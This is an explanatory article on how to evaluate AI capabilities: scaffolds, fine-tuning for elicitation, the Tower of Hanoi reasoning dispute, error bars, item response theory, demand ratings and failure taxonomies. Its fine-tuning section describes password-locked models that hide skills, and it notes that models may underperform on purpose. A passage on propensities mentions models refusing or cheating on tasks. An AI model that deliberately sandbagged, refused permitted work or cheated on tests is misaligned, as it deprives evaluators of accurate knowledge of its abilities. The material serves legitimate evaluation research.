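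For agents, the scaffold can matter more than any other choice in setting up the test. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The benchmark has 500 problems, so anyone who tested Kimi with only the worst scaffold would have wrongly concluded that 75 more problems were too hard for it.

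According to Epoch AI, a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but finding out what the best models can do requires the best available scaffold, such as the developer's own coding product. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses a standard scaffold, running every model in the same simple set-up with command-line access. A low score on such a scaffold supports the claim that one model did worse than another under the same conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of what either could do.

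Scaffolds also improve after a test is over. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a problem that a model failed before then may be worth retrying. But a tester who keeps adjusting a scaffold until the score rises may fit it to those particular problems. Testers can avoid this by developing the scaffold on one set of problems and measuring the result on another.

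### Fine-tuning, and capabilities hidden on purpose

Fine-tuning is usually the most expensive method, and a gain from it is the hardest to interpret because further training may bring out a capability the model already had or teach it a new one. The amount of training can help show which happened, since a few dozen examples could teach a model to use a certain format but are unlikely to teach it to program.

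To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose true capability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

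Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover a locked skill completely. Training on one skill could also unlock others, including skills locked with a different password. The examples can't have taught the model those other skills, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning was bringing out skills the model already had. When the researchers could score answers but had no good examples to train on, rewarding the model for better answers often worked too, though less dependably. This method matters most for a model that exceeds human experts, because nobody could write the examples.

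In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid capabilities more thoroughly, using training that disrupted the model's internal activity when the password was missing. Prompting still recovered performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. A failure that persists after fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence of incapacity than one that persists after prompting alone. However, the researchers had hidden these capabilities by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may undo that more easily than it removes obstacles that arise naturally.

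A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case a clearer task or a larger budget may not help.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a paper from Apple set off a long argument about whether failures on puzzles showed a limit of reasoning models or a fault in the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

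- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. The solver has to swap the colours by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
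- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to its ordinary counterpart, V3. They ran 25 attempts at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and checked every move with a program.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks for Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

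The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), blamed the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One of its objections was beyond dispute. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored them as failures, so a model that correctly recognised the puzzle as impossible would have got no credit.

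Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks fit within 64,000 tokens and 13 do not. But the collapse came much earlier:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
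| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

An earlier draft of the reply put the limit at about seven disks because it assumed that models had to write out the whole list again at every step. After readers pointed out that this was wrong, Lawsen instead proposed that models choose to stop early, citing a replication posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it was cutting its answer short.

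In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their results on the remaining puzzles by looking at where the errors occurred. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had stopped to save space should have left a correct but unfinished list of moves, so these errors are strong evidence that output length doesn't explain the failures at that size.

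DeepSeek-R1 was also rerun at temperature zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. If random choices had caused the errors, accuracy should have improved. Instead, accuracy at eight disks fell to zero, from 18.2% with normal sampling. This rules out bad luck in picking tokens as the cause, but the model could still be making occasional mistakes in a long calculation.

Occasional mistakes are enough to produce what looks like a collapse, without any sudden change in how the solver reasons. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a solver that gets 99% of moves right usually succeeds at five disks but almost always fails at eight (see the last column of the table). But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the number of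 disks should not affect when the first error occurs.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, but acknowledged that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could state the algorithm. It doesn't show that they could work it out, since programs for Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, and it doesn't test whether they could carry it out themselves. Shojaee and colleagues gave a similar reason for barring tools, comparing the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. Barring tools is reasonable if the claim is about carrying out long procedures unaided, but a test without tools isn't enough to support a claim about whether a model can solve the puzzle.

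*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length objection with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position reached, so no single answer had to be long. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

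When River Crossing was restricted to solvable cases, by contrast, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, where few solutions exist, so the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues had defended their River Crossing result by pointing to failures with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Gemini had little trouble with such cases, which suggests that those failures were specific to the models in the Apple study and not general to reasoning models.

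Later in 2025, a system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a task of more than a million moves, without a single error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each call to a model one move to make from the current position. They sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

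pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of four votes, about one decision in 100 million is wrong, which gives roughly a 99% chance of a perfect run. Relatively small models without a reasoning mode were enough. However, the scaffold handled much of the task, because the researchers had defined the steps in advance and software passed the position from one call to the next. The result shows that models can make the individual moves very reliably and that a system built from them can solve the puzzle, but not that a model could solve it in one answer.

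Newer models undermine the broader conclusions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently produced plans close to the shortest possible in Blocks World, and that its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan instead of shrinking. Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had made this puzzle unnecessarily hard. Their prompt asked for the shortest solution, although their program accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

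Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still found sharp drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle, but stronger models generally reached harder levels before the drop, and GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its tests. They interpret a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching instead of reasoning. A simpler explanation, at least for puzzles like Hanoi, is that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long solution. They also used only one prompt for each puzzle, failed any answer that departed from the required format, and did not raise the token limit for harder levels. Nearly every model failed every level of Sudoku, which is a reason to check the test before concluding that the models cannot solve it.

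The claim that survived is narrower than the original. Several reasoning models of 2025, working without tools, made mistakes in long sequences of simple moves well before they ran out of tokens, even when the prompt included the algorithm. It remains unclear whether they chose the wrong moves or lost track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) lets a tester distinguish these errors by providing the best strategy in the prompt and requiring the model to write down each move and the resulting position.

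### What a defensible "cannot" has to state

Like any capability claim, a claim that a model cannot do something has to specify the exact model and the test conditions, and should give the test date. Lin recommends that any description of a capability specify the software around the model, its tools and how the software picks tokens. For a negative claim, the prompt, the answer format and the token limit matter just as much, because any of them could have caused the failure.

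A claim that a model cannot do a task should state which methods the testers tried, how many attempts they made, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If the last scaffold added 10 points, the next might raise the score further. If several different methods added nothing, the failure is more likely to reflect a real limit. The testers can strengthen their case by showing that the same methods recover a capability that was deliberately hidden in another model. If the methods don't recover it, their failure on the original model is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability being tested.

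A defensible statement about the Apple experiments would be: "In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 almost never solved Tower of Hanoi with nine to twelve disks when it had to list every move in one response of up to 64,000 tokens, without tools, in 25 attempts at each size. Setting the temperature to zero did not help. We did not try fine-tuning the model or asking for a few moves at a time."

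## Deciding what the scores show: sampling error, comparisons and prediction

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 items correctly on a sound test under fair conditions. Its score is 70%, but 200 other items of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that developers tend to print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain the lead. The calculations for this are old and mostly simple.

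### The error in a single score

Miller imagines that testers drew their items at random from a much larger pool of similar ones. The tester wants to know what the model would score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far the score on a sample typically falls from that figure. When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For 70% on 200 items, this gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, in this case from about 64% to 76%. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times with new items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the score on the pool. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

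Some testers care only about the items they have, while others want to generalize beyond them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed statistical methods for both situations in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance across all similar questions. The choice of items adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A capability claim usually needs the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider. Even that interval covers only sampling error, so if all 200 items are easy sums, it describes performance only on easy sums.

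### Repeated runs

Running every item K times and averaging the results reduces the noise from a model's varying answers:

SE = √((B + W / K) / n)

B is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. In an example of Miller's, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Three ways of spending a testing budget then compare as follows:

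| Plan | Answers to score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 items, four runs each | 800 | 2.5 points |
| 800 items, one run each | 800 | 1.8 points |

Adding new items reduces the standard error more than adding new runs, because no number of runs on the same 200 items could bring it below 2.0 points. A common mistake is to treat 800 answers to 200 items as answers to 800 separate items, which would give a standard error of 1.8 points instead of the correct 2.5.

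Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers agree, but Miller advises against lowering it for that purpose. If a model gets a true-or-false item right 60% of the time, it would get that item right every time at temperature zero, and it would always get wrong an item that it now gets right 40% of the time. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly, but the items would differ more from each other. In the example above, B would triple. The average score can also change, and it would describe the model at a setting that users may not choose.

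Whether to spend a testing budget on more questions or on repeated runs depends on the task. NIST describes two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about small tables varied mostly from question to question. Models were less consistent across repeated runs of the same question when they judged whether arguments were logically valid. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions on the table task.

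### Items that share a source

The basic formula assumes that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 200 items come from 40 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the margin grows by a factor of √2.2, from 6.4 points to 9.4. The 200 items give about the same precision as 91 unrelated items.

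Real effects can be larger. Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, but raised it by only about 10% on another, RACE-H. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew tests of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, the collection of school mathematics templates, and gave them to a small mathematics model. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each test used ten versions of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so for the ten-template tests it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

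Miller's remedy, the clustered standard error, estimates the similarity within groups from the test results, so it needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole groups, on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks. When all 40 tasks came from one software project, none of the intervals contained the score on the full benchmark, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu then estimated ρ from other systems' published results and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, after which about 95% of them contained the full-benchmark score. A tester planning a new study can do the same calculation, though systems differ in how much their results vary between projects.

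### Comparing two sets of results

Suppose a developer changes the model's prompt, and accuracy on the same 200 items rises from 70% to 79%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error for the difference of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 200) = 0.043

and a 95% interval from 0.5 to 17.5 points. But hard items tend to be hard under both prompts, and comparing results item by item removes much of this shared variation. If b items changed from wrong to right and c changed from right to wrong, the standard error is

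SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 30 and c = 12, this is √(42 − 18² / 200) / 200 = 0.032. The interval shrinks to about 3 to 15 points without any more data. The same counts can be used to test whether the new prompt made any difference. If it didn't, each of the 42 changed items was equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen only about 0.8% of the time.

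The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is still uncertain. If the developer had decided beforehand that an improvement of less than 5 points wasn't worth having, this test would not show whether the improvement was large enough.

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how counting wins in a results table can mislead. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. The paired intervals show that only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from noise, because the mathematics test has 5,000 items and the programming test has 164. The models may still differ on the other two tests. The interval for programming includes a deficit of 7.2 points for Galleon, which is much larger than its lead in mathematics.

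### How many items a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Testers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which for a paired comparison requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, V is roughly the share of items on which the two results disagree. If that share is 20%, the test needs about 190 items to detect a difference of 9 points, 630 for 5 points and 1,740 for 3 points. The developer with 200 items could expect to notice a gain of 9 points but would probably miss one of 3.

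In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 items, and Miller recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000. The example uses V = 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the number to about 730. It also assumes that the tester can read the model's exact probability of answering each item correctly. If each model instead gives one sampled answer per item, and the other assumptions stay the same, the test needs about 3,600 items. Few tests of difficult work are close to that size, so they can reliably detect only large differences between models.

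The same arithmetic applies to a prediction of no difference, such as the one about carries in 12-digit sums. Suppose accuracy on the 300 pairs of sums is the same with and without carries, and the model gets only one of the two sums right in 20% of the pairs. The 95% interval for the difference then extends 5 points either way, which excludes the 10-point fall that would refute the hypothesis. With 30 pairs, the interval would extend 16 points either way and would not exclude that fall.

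### Small tests and zero successes

The standard error formula breaks down when a model gets everything wrong. If p is 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester could be certain that the model never succeeds. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making such a run of failures implausible. The chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

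p ≈ 3 / n

Shojaee and colleagues allowed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A model that fails all 25 could still have a success rate as high as about 12%. After 300 failures in a row, the upper limit is 1%.

This works only if the tries are independent. If a model fails 30 times on each of ten tasks, the 300 failures are good evidence that it rarely solves those ten. But the study sampled only ten tasks, so the model might still be able to solve as many as a quarter of other tasks of the same kind.

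Scores near 0 or 100% cause milder versions of the same problem. If a model gets 19 of 20 items right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that testers should stop using the formula on small tests. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy, and found that the "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

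They recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 19 correct answers out of 20, this interval runs from 76% to 99%. The other option is a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming every accuracy is equally likely and updates on the results. In the paper's simulations of related items, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave correct intervals at every sample size; Miller's clustered standard errors did not.

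The Bayesian methods had an advantage because the simulated accuracies came from the distribution they assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, the methods generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. The two papers disagree less than the title suggests, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of items. For a score of 140 out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 63.3% to 75.9% and the normal interval from 63.6% to 76.4%, so the choice hardly matters, but it does on a test with 20 or 30 items or when a score is close to 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval takes no more effort, so there is little reason not to use it for single scores.

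Official guidance has so far concentrated on getting testers to report uncertainty at all. In January 2026, NIST published draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators should also state the statistical model behind their analysis and its assumptions.

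### False alarms from many comparisons

A tester who wants to know where a model fails may divide the results into slices, such as long questions or questions with negative numbers, and test each slice for unusually low accuracy. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. With 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

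The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each slice is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real problems. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

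The method uses p-values. The p-value for a slice is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the slice were no different from the rest. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is its rank times 5% divided by the number of tests. In this invented example, six of the 20 slices have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.05 / 20) | Within limit? |
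|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0075 | No |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 | No |
| 6 | 0.0400 | 0.0150 | No |

The tester finds the last slice within its limit, here the fourth, and reports that slice and every slice above it. The tester therefore reports the third slice even though it missed its own limit. The tester would report six slices without any correction and only one with Bonferroni's correction.

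The correction works only if the tester counts every slice examined, including the ones that looked uninteresting. Keeping count is difficult when a person browses the errors by eye or software searches thousands of possible slices, so in those cases it is safer to test the best candidates on fresh items. Slices are also small. If 200 items divide evenly into 20 slices, each has ten items, and a score of 70% on one slice is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way.

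### From average scores to individual items

Even a precise average says nothing about which items a model will get right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives a separate forecast for every item. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

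P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and all items have a = 1.5. It then has an 82% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance on an item of difficulty 2. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score 50%. If 80% of the items were the easier kind, it would score 69% with exactly the same ability. METR's time horizon comes from a similar curve, with the time a task takes human experts as the measure of difficulty.

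Software estimates model abilities and item difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a table of which models got which items right. NIST's statistical mixed models work in much the same way. Applied to 22 AI models, they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also estimated the difficulty of every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so either the labels are poor or the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people.

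Knowing how questions relate to one another can save a lot of testing. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 100 selected questions, less than 1% of the test, with an average error under 2%. But selecting questions by how earlier models answered can fail when a new model has an unusual pattern of strengths, for instance because its developer specialised it for one field.

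That weakness is part of a wider problem with item response theory in AI. The estimates depend on which models and items are in the data, and both change every few months. The usual method also can't predict results on a new item, because the item has no difficulty estimate until some models have tried it.

### Rating tasks by their demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, get round this by rating the items before any model attempts them. Their collection, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Each item has a rating from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales:

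- eleven measure general capabilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe;
- five measure knowledge, such as natural science;
- two measure other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person.

A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. Rating so many items by hand would have been too expensive, so GPT-4o rated them using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

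To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the items on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. In the 2025 preprint's example, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% on 3,785 items that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would push its average below 40%, but the ability would stay the same because the success rate at each level would not change.

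A model with an ability of 4 fails half of the items at level 4, so it can't be trusted with them. If its curve followed the formula above with a = 1.5, it would reach 95% accuracy only at about level 2. The fit also includes an artificial point, zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. The highest item level is "5 or more", so ability estimates above 5 depend heavily on that point.

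The ratings help explain why benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing can disagree. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, both tests of mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while the harder test demands about 4 or 5. On this account, the two benchmarks could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason because they test different levels of the same abilities.

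### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, which took an item's 19 numbers and returned the probability that the model would get it right. They compared it with two predictors that worked from the text of the question: one used standard numerical representations of its words, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A predictor with no information scores 0.5. The preprint reports these averages, which give more weight to the more accurate models:

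| Predictor | Tasks like those in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word representations | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures, although training with them took seconds and fine-tuning took hundreds of hours. The ratings did better when the researchers held back whole tasks or benchmarks from training. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, so items with a forecast of 70% came out right about 70% of the time. On new benchmarks, the average gap between forecast and result was about 4 points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes items hard.

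An AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor still puts one in four pairs in the wrong order. The predictor is more useful for estimating how a model will do on a new set of tasks than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The results were also weakest for reasoning models, the kind people now use most. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which is plausible because o1 got 84% of the collection right. Today's leading models are much stronger, so the collection would need many harder items to find where they fail.

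### Can a few numbers describe a model's abilities?

Good predictions don't prove that a model has 18 separate abilities, because many of the scales rise and fall together across the items. The preprint reports that six of them predicted success about as well as the full set, whereas the published paper states that no subset tested came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. If six scales are enough for prediction, the other twelve have to be justified by what they explain, which is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues also judge a scale by whether people can understand it, and acknowledge that the ratings have no correct values to check against.

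An ability profile also leaves out what a model tends to do, such as refusing tasks or cheating on them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings but argues for measuring propensities too.

The most serious objection is that a model can perform very differently on two items with the same demands. GPT-4 was far better at decoding ciphers with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2, and no scale of reasoning or knowledge would rate those tasks differently. ADeLe's scale for unusual items might separate them, but only if the rater knew which shifts are common in web text. Otherwise both ciphers would get the same ratings, and the predictor would give both the same chance of success.

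## Sorting individual errors into systematic failures

McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers from how OpenAI had trained it. Often nobody has such a theory, and the tester starts with a collection of wrong answers.

Any wrong answer fits many descriptions. Suppose a model outputs 13 when asked how many days there are from 20 February to 5 March 2028. The correct answer is 14. This is an error about dates, an error in subtraction, an error on a short question, and an error on an interval that includes 29 February. Each description covers a different set of questions. To find a failure mode, the tester has to work out which description predicts the model's errors on new questions.

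### Reading errors by hand

Suppose the date question comes from a test of 500 such questions, of which the model got 60 wrong. The tester should read those 60 errors and a random sample of 60 correct answers. If 33 of the errors and 34 of the correct answers came from questions with the word "between", the word doesn't predict errors, but a tester who read only the errors might conclude that it confuses the model.

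Intervals that include 29 February are rarer. They account for 18 of the 60 errors, but only 3 of the 60 sampled correct answers. At that rate, about 22 of all 440 correct answers involve a leap day, so the model got 18 of roughly 40 leap-day questions wrong. That is about 45%, compared with about 9% of the other questions.

Some published studies look only at failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies problems in runs that ended in a wrong answer and acknowledges that this misses problems in successful runs. Without successful runs for comparison, nobody can tell whether a behaviour makes failure more likely or is simply common.

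The reader first writes a short note on each error, such as "left out 29 February" or "counted both end dates", before choosing any categories. This is called open labelling. Ready-made categories are quicker to apply, but the reader may force errors into categories that don't fit. After a few dozen errors, the reader merges notes that describe the same thing and writes a codebook. Each entry has a name, a definition, a clear example and a near miss that doesn't count. The entry for "counted both end dates", for instance, needs a rule for questions that ask for an inclusive count.

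A second person then applies the codebook without seeing the first person's labels. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two readers each find "ignored a colleague's warning" in 5 of 100 transcripts, but only one transcript is on both lists. They still agree on 92 of the 100, because neither reader marked the other 91. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

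κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both readers had applied the label at random, but as often as they actually did. In the example pₑ is 0.905, so κ is only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) used agreement between annotators to build MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. In these systems, several agents divide up a task and exchange messages, but they often do little better than one agent working alone. The study covered seven systems and more than 200 tasks, and six expert annotators took part. The researchers refined the categories over repeated checks of agreement, reaching a kappa of 0.88. The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and failure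 to verify the result.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the share of failures in most of these modes, and its figures match MAST's own. The largest are repeating a step without making progress (15.7%), acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%). Withholding information from another agent, which seems like a typical teamwork failure, accounts for 0.8%. The misalignment group makes up 32.3%, but nearly two thirds of that is acting against stated reasoning and drifting off the task, which an agent could do on its own. The taxonomy therefore suggests that many of these failures have little to do with how the agents work together.

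### Finding where a run went wrong

An agent's transcript may contain dozens of mistakes, many of them consequences of earlier ones. For example, an agent asked to total a year's invoices might open a folder that contains only six months of them. It adds the figures correctly, and a second agent checks the sum and approves it. A reader who starts from the end of the transcript would record a verification failure, although the error began when the first agent chose the folder.

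The reader should look for the first decisive error, which is the earliest mistake that the run did not recover from. The tester can check the choice by correcting that step and rerunning the agents from there. If they usually succeed, the step was decisive. In the invoice example, the second agent could still have caught the mistake, so a single label would lose information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows several labels per run for this reason.

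A final score can hide why a system failed. *MASLab* (2025) examined the error logs of AgentVerse, a system that first has a model "recruit" a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, format errors that left the system with no final answer accounted for 57% of the failures on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 53% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Anyone who saw only the scores might have blamed the model's mathematical ability. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusual, so the percentages don't generalize to other systems.

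### Grading open-ended work

Research articles and charts have no answer key, so people have to judge them. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they expect of human work (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

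*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a further study that Epoch AI published in November, again tested six models on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results. Leading the index therefore did not mean that a model's work was good enough to replace an employee's.

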